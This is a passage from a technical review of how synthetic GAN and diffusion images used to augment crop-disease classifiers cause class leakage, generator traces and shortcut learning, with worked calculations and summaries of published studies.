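In 2022, Rangwani and colleagues proposed the penalty in the third row to prevent collapse. On ImageNet-LT, a larger unbalanced collection, it cut FID from 37.20 to 24.78 but lowered the within-class score only from 47.41 to 44.42. On iNaturalist 2019, a collection of 1,010 species, the within-class score got slightly worse. Rangwani (2024) acknowledges in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* that the penalty leads to class confusion on large datasets. This is probably because keeping a class's own parameters small also limits how much the class can differ from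 others.

NoisyTwins addresses both problems. During training it makes two slightly different copies of the numbers that represent a class and pairs both with the same random input. One loss term penalizes the generator if the two copies produce different internal codes, which keeps the class consistent. Another discourages different parts of the code from carrying the same information, which preserves variety. On ImageNet-LT this lowered the within-class score from 47.41 to 39.74, which reduced the problems but did not eliminate them.

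Cars and trucks differ much more than two leaf spots do, so a crop researcher with 2,000 photographs of one brown leaf spot disease and 50 of another should expect at least as much confusion between them, even if the generator's FID is good.

### Labels can cause collapse when photographs are few

Shahbazi, Danelljan and colleagues (2022) found in *Collapse by Conditioning* that labels made a GAN perform worse on small collections, even though they provide extra information. They trained StyleGAN2 with and without labels on four collections, each with 20 classes and 1,170 to 2,410 images. Adding labels raised FID from 23 to 100 on carnivore faces, from 24 to 42 on food, from 27 to 55 on birds and from 20 to 61 on a mixed set of animal faces. With labels, the generated images within a class had the same structure and pose and differed mainly in colour.

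When the team varied the size of the carnivore collection, labels helped above about 5,000 images and hurt below that. To remedy this, they trained without labels for the first 2,000 steps and phased them in over the next 2,000, so the generator learned what the classes have in common before learning to separate them. FID fell to between 14 and 22, and on all four collections it was better than when training without labels.

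Tuning the model's settings can also help avoid the collapse. Rangwani and colleagues tuned an ordinary conditional StyleGAN2 for *NoisyTwins* and report FIDs of about 23 on carnivore faces and 20 on animal faces, compared with 100 and 61 for Shahbazi and colleagues. The set-ups differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that the settings caused much of the collapse.

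For crops, this makes it difficult to choose a generator. Four diseases with 50 photographs each make 200 images, far below 5,000. One conditional GAN trained on all four can apply what it learns about leaves from one disease to the others, but it risks collapse and leakage. Training a separate GAN for each disease, as in the grape study, avoids the leakage that shared weights can cause, but the GANs can't share what they learn about leaves.

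### Diffusion models leak too

*CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues, 2025) describes "feature borrowing" in diffusion models trained on unbalanced collections. In one collection, the most common class had 500 pictures and the rarest had five. Tulips had about seven, according to the formula for class sizes. A diffusion model with an earlier correction for imbalance generated small tulips on large areas of grass apparently borrowed from the animal classes. A model with another correction, designed to transfer knowledge from common to rare classes, generated tulips that looked like other flowers.

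Rodriguez and colleagues argue that imbalance between classes matters more than the small number of images. They mapped the features inside the network and found that rare classes overlapped heavily with common ones, but that the overlap was much weaker in a balanced collection with few images per class. If they are right, 50 photographs of every disease may be safer for a shared generator than 50 of one and 5,000 of another. The evidence is thin, though, because it is mainly two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional features, and such maps can distort distances.

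The paper's method adds a training term that pushes the internal features of different classes apart. On the collection with the tulips, it achieved an FID of 5.37, compared with 7.70 for a standard diffusion model. This is weak evidence of less class leakage because FID doesn't use class labels.

*Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that a standard diffusion model trained on an unbalanced dataset generated images unrelated to their rare labels, "pretzel" and "orange". The model also produced near-copies of training images.

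The best test of how this affects a classifier is *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The team used 9,721 photographs of animals, plants and fungi, with 5 to 80 for each of 810 species. They generated extra training images with four methods based on Stable Diffusion, then trained classifiers to recognize species, families or orders.

| Task | Classes | Accuracy with real photographs only | Accuracy with generated images added |
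|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 810 | 41.88% | 32.91% to 38.96% |
| Family | 339 | 47.85% | 43.91% to 45.06% |
| Order | 123 | 54.96% | 53.16% to 55.42% |

All four methods reduced accuracy at the species level, and the reduction shrank as the classes became broader. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to wrong details in the generated images, some of which did not show the intended species at all. They did not count those images, so distribution shift may account for part of the loss. At the order level, accuracy tended to rise for insects and fungi that stood out from their background, but it fell for some plant categories. The features that identify plants, such as the shape and colour of leaves and stems, were less distinct in the photographs, and disease symptoms are often even less distinct.

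Generated images can improve accuracy even on fine-grained classes. With ten photographs per class, the best method raised accuracy from 69.94% to 73.56% on bird species and from 52.64% to 59.62% on aircraft models. It first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the photographs. Without fine-tuning, large changes to a photograph often produced the wrong bird or no recognizable bird.

Microscope pictures of blood cells are closer to leaf disease, since the eight cell types differ in subtle features such as the shape of the nucleus. With 25 pictures per type, accuracy was 77.67% without generated images. It rose to 86.67% with a method that changed each picture only slightly, and fell to 70.44% with one that repainted a cell of one type as another. The fine-tuned generators produced plausible cells that lacked the details distinguishing the types.

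*Generative diffusion models for agricultural AI* (2025) also reports gains on crop images. Adding generated images raised accuracy from 0.779 to 0.843 on tomato and from 0.602 to 0.765 on cassava. Accuracy was highest with four generated images for every real one, though it had begun to level off before that ratio, perhaps because of noise in the data. These results are good evidence that leakage need not cancel the benefit of more images, but they are weaker evidence about new farms because they come from benchmark collections.

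Rai, Schumann and Boyd (2025), in *PhytoSynth*, saw leakage between diseases directly. They fine-tuned three versions of Stable Diffusion on photographs of watermelon with anthracnose or downy mildew. When they trained on more than one disease at a time, the models fused the lesions into symptoms that neither disease produces. The paper recommends training on a single disease and warns against mixing cucumber and watermelon leaves, even though downy mildew attacks both. Even the largest model often drew holes or thick black lines instead of lesions. The paper does not give rates for these faults.

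### When translation changes the wrong thing

A CycleGAN that turns healthy leaves into diseased ones can produce the wrong disease even if it handles only one disease. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, demonstrated the cause in a controlled experiment with simulated brain scans. They trained CycleGANs to convert one type of scan into another, which should change the image's contrast and leave any tumour in place. They kept the share of input scans with a tumour at 50% and varied the share among the target scans, which show the CycleGAN what its output should look like, from 0% to 100% in 11 steps.

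The team then converted 300 new scans, 53% of them with tumours, and had a classifier count the tumours in the output. Faithful conversion would give the same count for every model. With the CycleGANs, the count rose with the share of tumours in the target set. A model trained only on healthy targets removed tumours, and one trained only on tumour targets added them to healthy brains. The classifier was only about 80% accurate, so the individual counts are rough, but the team used the same classifier for every model and the trend was clear.

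They also trained 11 GANs on matched pairs of scans and 11 networks that minimized only the difference between pixels. Both kinds changed the diagnosis less often than the other 11 of the 33 models. The pixel-based networks were the most faithful, except when their training set contained no tumours at all. Crop researchers can rarely use either kind, because both need matched pairs.

Cohen and colleagues warn doctors against diagnosing from converted scans, but say they do not mean to discourage using such images to train classifiers. For crops, adding a disease is the purpose of the conversion. But the experiment implies that the generator will copy the whole mix of symptoms in the diseased photographs. If one in ten of the black-rot photographs also shows esca, the discriminator will push the generator to put esca on about 75 of 750 leaves. Training a separate generator for each disease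 does not prevent this, because the esca is already in the black-rot photographs.

Translation has other faults that damage labels in much the same way. The symptom may be missing, it may lie on the background, or a change of colour may take its place. The cycle-consistency loss prevents none of these, as its formula shows. If G and F both leave every picture alone, then F(G(x)) = x and the loss is zero. If G adds a yellow tint c to every pixel and F subtracts it, then

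$$F(G(x))=(x+c)-c=x$$

and the loss is again zero, as long as no pixel exceeds its maximum brightness. A spot painted on the soil costs no more than a spot painted on the leaf. Only the discriminator can object, and it may overlook a lesion a few pixels wide. Cap and colleagues note that the only clue to an early infection may be a tiny dot or a faint wrinkle.

A classifier trained on disease-labelled images that lack symptoms will raise false alarms on healthy leaves. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of the translations in the grape study had come out looking healthy. Each of the three diseases would then have 75 healthy-looking images, or 225 in total, against 800 photographs labelled healthy. About 22% of the healthy-looking images in the training set would have a disease label. A yellow tint does a different kind of harm. Leaves turn yellow from many diseases and from lack of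 nutrients, so the classifier would learn a sign that barely separates them.

Backgrounds change because an ordinary CycleGAN's discriminator scores the whole image. If the diseased leaves came from one greenhouse, the generator can easily improve its score by making the background look like that greenhouse. Cap and colleagues found that CycleGAN altered the background along with the cucumber leaf. They also tried AR-GAN, a variant that Nazki and colleagues had trained on tomato images almost filled by the leaf. AR-GAN mostly failed to add any symptoms to photographs with realistic backgrounds.

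LeafGAN deals with this by finding the leaf first. A separate network produces a mask S, which is 1 on the leaf and 0 elsewhere, and the discriminator sees only the masked leaf. An extra loss penalizes changes to everything else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{background}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert(1-S_x)\odot(G(x)-x)\rVert_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_y\big[\lVert(1-S_y)\odot(F(y)-y)\rVert_1\big]$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so only background pixels count. To get the mask without hand-drawn outlines, the team trained a classifier to distinguish whole leaves, parts of leaves and other objects, then located the pixels that led it to classify an image as "whole leaf". The class for parts of leaves mattered because a classifier trained only to separate leaves from other objects relied on a few scattered patches.

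The mask controls where the image changes but does not ensure that the change shows the right disease. LeafGAN still failed on some powdery mildew images.

### Leakage as label noise

To a classifier, a generated leaf that shows disease B under label A is a mislabelled example of B. The damage depends on how many correctly labelled examples of B there are to outweigh it. Let G be the number of images generated under label A, ε the share of them that show B, and n the number of images that show B and have label B. Among all the training images that look like B, the share labelled A is

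$$q=\frac{\varepsilon G}{\varepsilon G+n}$$

Suppose the class for disease A has 200 real and 800 generated images, and 15% of the generated ones show disease B. Then 120 images that look like B are labeled A.

| Training images of B | B-like images labelled A | B-like images labelled B | Share labelled A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 1,000 | 10.7% |
| 100 | 120 | 100 | 54.5% |
| 100, each counted ten times | 120 | 1,000 | 10.7% |
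| 100 real and 900 generated, of which 15% show A | 120 | 865 | 12.2% |

When B has 1,000 images of its own, far more of the images that look like B are labelled B than A. When it has only 100, most are labelled A, so the classifier learns to label B as A. The two labels are equally common when εG equals n, here at a leakage rate of 12.5%. A leakage rate that does little harm to a common disease can therefore wipe out recall for a rare one.

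The danger is greatest when a researcher adds generated images to one disease but not to a rarer, similar one. Counting each image of the rare disease ten times, a standard correction for unbalanced classes, restores the balance. Generating images for both diseases also restores it, but then 765 of the 865 correctly labelled images of B come from a generator, which brings the problems of distribution shift.

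The most important assumption in the arithmetic is that the leaked images look exactly like real cases of B. If they contain generator traces, a classifier could learn that B-like lesions with traces mean A and those without traces mean B. It would then still recognize B in real photographs, and the harm would be smaller than the table suggests. This distinction is less reliable if B also has generated images, because traces then appear under both labels.

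The calculation also assumes that every leaked image shows B alone. Many will show lesions of both diseases, and the classifier may then rely more on A's lesions than on B's. The calculation further assumes that the classifier picks the majority label for images it cannot tell apart. Real networks do not switch abruptly at 50%, and they can memorize mislabelled images, so recall for B would probably start to fall before the tipping point and might not reach zero after it.

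### Why experts miss it

Having a plant pathologist inspect the generated images will not always reveal leakage, because a photograph often shows too little to settle the diagnosis. Rai and colleagues took 472 field photographs of watermelon plants with anthracnose, but kept only 12 after filtering them with a plant pathologist's help, because the other 460 did not show the symptoms clearly. A generator trained on such unclear photographs would produce more of them, and nobody could say with confidence which ones showed the wrong disease.

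Similar diseases make this worse. Tomato leaf mould and Septoria leaf spot, for example, can be hard to tell apart in a photograph. An expert who takes 10% of real cases of A for B will appear to find 10% leakage in the output of a perfect generator. If the expert recognizes B correctly with probability s and mistakes A for B with probability f, the share of generated images that the expert calls B is

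$$o=\varepsilon s+(1-\varepsilon)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

With s at 90% and f at 10%, a true leakage rate of 15% is measured as 22%. To correct for this, a researcher has to estimate s and f by mixing real photographs with confirmed diagnoses into the set without telling the expert. Even after this correction, 100 generated images give a 95% range of roughly 5% to 25% for the leakage rate. The tipping point of 12.5% in the example above lies inside that range, so the researcher could not determine from this check whether B was safe. A classifier trained on real photographs, as in GAN-test, can replace the expert and make it practical to check thousands of images, but its misclassifications need the same correction.

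Mixed infections make class leakage harder to define. A leaf can have two diseases at once, but a collection with one label per photograph records only one of them. If a generated leaf labelled A has a few lesions of B, the generator may have made an error or accurately depicted a double infection. In either case, the classifier receives an image showing lesions of B with the label A.

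## When a classifier learns the generator instead of the disease

Classifiers can often tell a generated lesion from a photographed one, contrary to the assumption behind the leakage arithmetic. Generators leave regular patterns that cameras do not produce, many of them too faint for a person to see. If these patterns appear mostly under one label, a classifier can score well in training by recognising the generator's output instead of the disease.

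### How upsampling leaves a pattern

A generator builds an image by enlarging a small grid of numbers in several steps, usually doubling the height and width each time. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) point out in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* that the two most common ways of doubling are both equivalent to inserting a zero after every value, then applying a filter that replaces each value with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours.

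If a plain patch of leaf has a brightness of 5 everywhere, one row of it is 5, 5, 5, 5. When the generator doubles the row's length by inserting zeros, it becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0. A filter that adds half of each neighbour then turns every zero into a 5. If training leaves that weight at 0.45 instead of 0.5, the row comes out as 5, 4.5, 5, 4.5 and so on. In two dimensions, this alternation forms a faint checkerboard.

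The same thing happens to any pattern, as the discrete Fourier transform shows. The transform describes a row of N values x(n) as a sum of waves, and X(k) gives the strength and position of the wave with k cycles across the row. Together the strengths make up the row's spectrum. After zero insertion the row has 2N values, but only the original N contribute:

$$X'(k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i k(2n)/(2N)}=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

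Replacing k with k + N multiplies each term by $e^{-2\pi i n}$, which is 1. So X′(k + N) = X′(k), and the longer row's spectrum contains the original spectrum twice. The second copy adds fine texture that the original picture didn't have. The filter has to remove this texture without blurring real detail, but CycleGAN learns the filter's weights in training, which doesn't guarantee that the filter will do so. Zhang and colleagues expected the generator's two doublings to leave traces at a quarter and three quarters of the spectrum's width and height, and they found bright spots there in the spectrum of one generated face.

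Later GANs, such as BigGAN and StyleGAN, fill the gaps with a fixed method before applying learned filters. This largely removed the visible checkerboard but left traces in the spectrum. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) averaged the spectra of 10,000 images at a time. In photographs, the power of a wave falls roughly with the square of its frequency. The GAN spectra often had a grid-like pattern on top of that decline, and StyleGAN's faces also had too much power at the highest frequencies.

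To test whether upsampling was the cause, Frank and colleagues trained StyleGAN three times on pictures of bedrooms, with a smoother filter each time. They then used a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, to separate generated images from photographs by their spectra. Its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 86.0% and then 84.2%. Smoother filters weakened the trace, but a small neural network could still separate the two kinds of image perfectly.

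Training a GAN to avoid the problem has had mixed results. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, added a penalty for unrealistic spectra and report that it prevented high-frequency errors. Frank and colleagues tried a similar penalty and a second discriminator that examined frequencies. Each either had no effect or made training collapse. The network in *Dual discriminator GAN-based synthetic crop disease image generation* later took the second approach, with an extra discriminator for high frequencies.

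### How reliably detectors find traces

Under favourable conditions, classifiers can detect GAN images almost perfectly. Frank and colleagues used a linear classifier to tell StyleGAN faces from real ones. It classified all 10,000 test images correctly when it used their frequency spectra, but only 75.8% when it used their pixels.

CycleGAN is the more relevant case for crops. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish photographs of horses from zebra images that CycleGAN had turned into horses. Using image spectra, it correctly classified every new horse image and averaged 92.9% accuracy across 14 categories, including apples, oranges and city streets. The trace therefore depends more on the generator than on the subject. It also varies with the generator's design. Detectors trained on CycleGANs with learned upsampling filters were only 54.0% accurate on CycleGANs with fixed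 ones, barely better than guessing.

Resizing and compression remove some of the evidence. Halving an image's width and height discards the finest waves and any trace in them. JPEG compression rounds the strengths of fine waves more coarsely than those of broad ones, so a weak trace can disappear. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) measured the effect on five detectors without retraining them. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%.

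| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | JPEG quality 70 | JPEG quality 30 | Half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% | 92.7% |
| CuRe (the paper's own) | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 92.2% |

Heavy compression lowered the scores of the four older detectors by 9 to 17 points, but CuRe's by only about two. The detector in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also lost little on another benchmark, falling from 98.6% to 96.2% at JPEG quality 60 and to 97.3% at half size. The detector in *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) had the best average over 14 kinds of degradation, 92.1%, but scored lower than GAPL and DDA at half size and at JPEG qualities below 80.

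The type of generator also matters. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) compared StarGAN, a translation GAN, with Midjourney, a commercial generator that the paper classes as a diffusion model. Heavy compression hurt detection of Midjourney's images more than StarGAN's, perhaps because diffusion traces lie mainly in the highest spatial frequencies. GAN traces may therefore survive a phone's compression better than diffusion traces do.

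Improved generators still leave traces. In *DailyBench* (2026), a detector trained on images from Qwen-Image was still almost perfect under mild compression, both on that generator and on Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. At JPEG quality 50, it still identified 81.7% of images correctly for FLUX.2 and 73.8% for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

JPEG compression can make generated images easier or harder to detect. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested a detector that encodes and decodes an image, then measures how much the result differs from the original. The paper measured performance as the chance that the detector would rank a random generated image above a random photograph. Compressing every image to JPEG quality 50 lowered this chance from 0.825 to 0.776 when one network measured the difference, but raised it from 0.740 to 0.762 when another network did.

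The way images are saved can reveal which ones are generated, even if the generator is perfect. In *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of images containing text, all the generated images are PNG files, which lose no detail, while some of the real ones are JPEGs. A detector could use the marks of JPEG compression as evidence that an image is real. A crop researcher creates the same difference by mixing JPEG photographs from a phone with PNG images saved from a GAN. Converting the photographs to PNG doesn't remove the difference, because the compression has already changed their pixels.

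Detection benchmarks probably understate how easily a crop classifier can find a generator's traces, because they often test detectors on generators and kinds of processing that were absent from the training data. A classifier trained on a mixture of real and GAN images has hundreds of examples from the same generator, all processed in the same way. This makes it similar to a detector retrained on processed images, which regains most of the accuracy lost to processing. Frank and colleagues had a network decide whether an image was real or came from one of four GANs. Its accuracy was 71.9% when they compressed about half the test images, and rose to 94.8% when they also compressed about half the training images.

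Zhang and colleagues saw an even larger recovery with JPEG compression, from 48.1% to 89.3%. But they describe compressing only the generated images, so the retrained detector may partly have learned to recognise compression. With resizing, the retrained detector scored 97.3%, above the 92.9% it had reached on untouched images, which fits that explanation.

### When a trace becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not when the classifier is used. Whether a trace left by the generator becomes a shortcut depends on the source–label correlation, which is how reliably you can tell an image's label from whether it is generated. Suppose a researcher has photographs of 900 healthy leaves and 100 blighted ones, and adds 800 generated images of blighted leaves to balance the classes. A rule based only on the trace would label every generated image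 blighted and every photograph healthy.

| Training images | Number | Answer from the source-only rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, healthy | 900 | Healthy | 900 |
| Real, blighted | 100 | Healthy | 0 |
| Generated, blighted | 800 | Blighted | 800 |
| Total | 1,800 | | 1,700 (94.4%) |

The rule scores 94.4% without looking at a single lesion. On a farm, where every image is a photograph, it calls every leaf healthy and its recall for blight is zero. The correlation between source and label, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

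$$\phi=\frac{800\times 900-0\times 100}{\sqrt{800\times 1000\times 900\times 900}}\approx 0.89$$

The zero in the numerator is the number of generated healthy leaves.

The researcher added the generated images to stop the classifier from missing blight. With the original 1,000 photographs, a classifier that called everything healthy would have made 100 errors. After the addition, the source-only rule makes 100 errors on the same photographs. A classifier that can detect the trace gets the 800 generated images right without making any more errors, and the photographs are as imbalanced as before.

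A classifier could also combine the two clues, calling every generated image blighted and checking photographs for lesions. Let a be the share of healthy photographs that it wrongly calls blighted and m the share of blighted ones that it misses. It makes 900a + 100m errors, so checking for lesions pays only if

$$900a+100m<100$$

If it misclassifies 10% of each kind, it makes 90 + 10 = 100 errors and does no better than the source-only rule. Early in training, before the classifier has learned to recognise lesions well, relying on the trace alone can work better. Later it may learn the lesions too, so a real classifier's recall would probably fall between zero and the recall achievable from lesions alone.

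The order in which networks learn features makes the shortcut more likely. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) made small artificial patterns in four classes, with one class limited to a narrow band of frequencies. A network learned that class first, whether the band was the lowest or the highest. In a set of ten kinds of photograph, the classes learned early were zebras, with unusually strong fine texture, and hummingbirds, with unusually little power at almost every frequency. Larger networks and standard augmentation did not fully prevent such shortcuts.

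A classifier may well learn the generator's trace early in training, because the trace is much the same in every generated image, whereas blight lesions vary in size, colour and position.

### What happens when one class is entirely generated

In 2024, Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl tested the extreme case in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*. They knew of no earlier study of how generator traces affect classifiers trained on generated images. Their classifier checked security labels, which are hologram stickers that show whether a product is genuine. Peeling a sticker off exposes a diagonal grid, and the classifier had to tell intact stickers from peeled ones in customers' phone scans.

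The team had 240,075 training scans of intact stickers and 19,796 of peeled ones. They trained BicycleGAN, an image-to-image GAN, and Palette, a diffusion model, to turn a factory picture of a sticker into a realistic phone scan. Each class had its own generator, which produced 50,000 images. The team then trained the same classifier, EfficientNet-B0, on different combinations of these images and tested it on 29,438 real scans of other stickers. Every figure is an average of five runs.

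| Intact stickers in training | Peeled stickers in training | Image size | Accuracy on intact | Accuracy on peeled | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Cropped | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| Real | Real | Full | 100% | 83% | 91% |
| GAN | Real | Cropped | 12% | 98% | 56% |
| GAN | Real | Full | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Diffusion | Real | Cropped | 42% | 96% | 76% |
| GAN | GAN | Cropped | 99% | 69% | 83% |
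| GAN | GAN | Full | 99% | 63% | 81% |
| Diffusion | Diffusion | Cropped | 88% | 73% | 81% |

When the classifier was trained only on real scans, its balanced accuracy was 91%. With GAN images for the intact class and real scans for the peeled class, balanced accuracy fell to between 50% and 56%, because the classifier labeled almost every real scan as peeled. With GAN images for both classes, balanced accuracy was between 81% and 83%.

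The classifier trained only on GAN images recognised 99% of real intact stickers, so the generated scans were good enough to teach it what an intact sticker looks like. On cropped images, replacing the generated peeled stickers in the training set with real ones cut that figure to 12%, although real images should have helped. Poor image quality cannot explain this drop. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to tell real images from generated ones instead of intact stickers from peeled ones.

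The table's row for the mixture with diffusion images contains an error. The two class accuracies, 42% and 96%, average 69%, not the stated 76%. Both averages are well below 81%, so the conclusion stands, but the size of the diffusion model's apparent advantage over the GAN is less certain.

FID did not reveal these problems. The diffusion model scored 11.6 on intact stickers and 11.0 on peeled ones, while the GAN scored 22.7 and 35.5 on cropped images. Lower is better, but the diffusion images still produced the shortcut. When both classes came from the same kind of generator, the classifier trained with diffusion images was no better than the one trained with GAN images. The diffusion model for peeled stickers also appeared to have memorised training scans.

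The team compared average spectra and found a distinct grid in the GAN images and fainter repeating patterns in the diffusion images. They then tried two ways of removing the patterns. Subtracting the average difference between generated and real spectra raised the accuracy on intact stickers in the GAN mixture only from 12% to 20%. Cutting out the peaks lowered it to 3% and also changed the colours and brightness of the images. The patterns were still visible after both treatments. (The paper's results for removing diffusion traces from the mixture are identical to those for the GAN, probably a copying error, so they show nothing about diffusion.)

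Both methods failed, so it is unclear which difference the classifier used. The grid is an obvious candidate, but the GAN images were also slightly blurred, and either the grid or the blur could have served as a shortcut.

Using the same kind of generator for both classes may not completely remove the shortcut. Because Wimmer and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, the patterns for intact and peeled stickers were similar but not identical. A classifier could use the difference, which may explain part of the drop from 91% to 81–83%, and distribution shift could explain the rest.

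### How the damage depends on the correlation

Most mixtures are less extreme, with some real images in every class. Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Simplicity*, varied the correlation step by step with a parameter α between 0 and 1. If each of two classes has k training images, the training set contains:

| | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | αk | (1 − α)k |
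| Class 2 | (1 − α)k | αk |

At α = 1, class 1 is entirely real and class 2 entirely generated. At α = 0, the reverse is true. At α = 0.5, knowing an image's source does not help predict its class. The source–label correlation is 2α − 1, so a negative value means that class 1 is mostly generated. The correlation of 0.89 in the blight example corresponds to an α of about 0.95.

The team used two tasks and made the images with diffusion models. In one, a small network learned to tell handwritten 2s from 4s, with 6,000 training images of each. In the other, a ResNet-18 learned to tell the standard two-chamber ultrasound view of the heart from the four-chamber view, with 400 training images of each.

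The test covered every class from both sources: real two-chamber views, generated two-chamber views, real four-chamber views and generated four-chamber views. At α = 1, the classifier did well on the two groups in its training data, real two-chamber and generated four-chamber views, but its accuracy on the other two was close to zero. At α = 0, the high- and low-accuracy groups were reversed. Around α = 0.5, small changes in α had little effect on accuracy in any of the four groups. The digits followed a similar pattern.

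At α = 1, the classifier would have learned to identify the image source very well, but its accuracy averaged over the four groups would be about 50%, no better than if it had learned nothing. On a test set with the same composition as the training set, it would score near 100%.

Babu and colleagues found that accuracy fell more suddenly for the heart scans than for the digits. They suggest that harder tasks make a network more likely to rely on the easier clue, which would be a problem for classifying leaf diseases. The idea is plausible, but the two tasks also used different classifiers and generators, and the digit task had 15 times as many training images.

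Half the training images are generated at every value of α, so the total share of generated images cannot explain why the classifier worked at 0.5 and failed at 0 and 1. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) suggests that the risk of learning "source-specific signals" grows with the proportion of generated images, but did not test this. In a typical crop mixture, researchers add generated images only to the rare classes, so the total share of generated images rises together with the link between an image's source and its class.

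The shortcut also appears with many classes and a recent generator. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) studied a classifier that learned 100 kinds of everyday object in ten stages. Each stage used photographs of ten new classes. Photographs of the earlier classes were no longer available, so a text-to-image model generated pictures to replace them. The classifier then assigned most real photographs of the earlier classes to the newest ones, because only the newest classes had photographs in that stage's training data. It could still tell the earlier classes apart when it had to choose only among those from the same stage, so it had not forgotten them.

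The classifier's average accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 70.5% when it was trained on photographs of every class. Training in stages can favour the newest classes for other reasons, but the fix suggests that the classifier was relying on whether an image was real or generated. The team compared real and generated images of the same new classes, found the directions in the network's features that separated the two, and weakened them. Accuracy rose to 67.7%, and to 69.7% with a further training term that pulled generated images towards real ones of their class.

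Removing those directions completely gave an accuracy of only 56.9%. Some of the information that separates the sources evidently also separates the classes, so a trace can't be removed without losing some of what distinguishes the classes. Using two generators instead of one, each for half the classes, raised the uncorrected accuracy only from about 33% to 39%.

### Why balancing cannot remove a bias among the photographs

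In the blight example, the researcher could add 800 generated healthy leaves as well. The source-only rule would then be right on 900 photographs and half of the 1,600 generated images, or 65.4% of the total. The correlation between image source and label would fall from 0.89 to 0.41. To classify the generated images correctly, the classifier would have to use the lesions. Some correlation would remain because nine in ten photographs would still show healthy leaves.

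Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove a general version of this point for collections that have a second bias, such as a background that goes with the label. Suppose most healthy leaves come from an open field and most blighted ones from a greenhouse. A researcher fills every combination of label and background up to 800 images:

| Background and source | Healthy | Blighted | Share blighted |
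|---|---|---|---|
| Open field, real | 800 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Open field, generated | 0 | 780 | 100% |
| Greenhouse, real | 100 | 80 | 44.4% |
| Greenhouse, generated | 700 | 720 | 50.7% |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% |

The background alone no longer predicts the label, since each background has 800 healthy and 800 blighted leaves, but background and source together predict it very well. A rule that uses only the source labels 1,580 of the 1,600 open-field images correctly, but it misses all 20 real blighted leaves.

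The theorem says that no choice of generated images can remove this problem. Let Y be the label, B the background and G the source. Assume that among the real photographs background b is more common than b′ in class y, while b′ is more common than b in class y′. Then in every mixture that keeps all these photographs and adds generated images,

$$P(Y\mid B,G)\neq P(Y)$$

for at least one combination of values. In other words, background and source together always carry some information about the label.

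The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that Y were independent of the pair (B, G) in some mixture. The share of a class made up of real photographs with a given background would then have to be the same in every class:

$$P(B=b,\,G=\text{real}\mid Y=y)=P(B=b,\,G=\text{real}\mid Y=y')$$

and likewise for b′. Adding generated images to class y makes real photographs a smaller part of it, but it shrinks the shares for b and b′ by the same factor. So b still has a larger share than b′ in class y, and b′ still has a larger share than b in class y′. The shares cannot match across the two classes for both backgrounds, which contradicts the assumption.

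The theorem applies only when the photographs are kept as they are. It does not cover discarding some of them or counting the rare ones several times, because either changes the proportions among the photographs. It also does not cover a collection without the crossed imbalance, which is why Babu and colleagues could remove the correlation between source and class entirely at α = 0.5.

The theorem is also compatible with balanced mixing being useful, because it establishes that some bias remains but not how strong it is or whether a classifier will use it. In a balanced set of generated images, the background doesn't help identify the class, so the classifier has to learn the lesions to classify the images correctly. It can then apply what it has learned to photographs, if it doesn't learn separate rules for each source.

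Qraitem and colleagues' results show both the benefit and the remaining bias. They used photographs of dogs and birds in which at least 95% of each class had the same kind of background, and generated the extra images with Stable Diffusion. They mainly measured accuracy on the combination of class and background where it was lowest.

| Training images | Worst combination, real test images | Worst combination, generated test images |
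|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 30.6% | Not given |
| Photographs, with generated images filling the gaps | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Photographs plus a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 80.7% |

Both ways of mixing worked much better than training on photographs alone. But with the balanced generated set, the classifier scored 32 points higher on generated images than on real ones, which suggests that it had learned to ignore the background mainly in generated images. Distribution shift may account for part of the difference. Training first on generated images and then on photographs, which keeps the two separate, raised the worst result on real images to 72.6%.

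### Traces can do harm without becoming a shortcut

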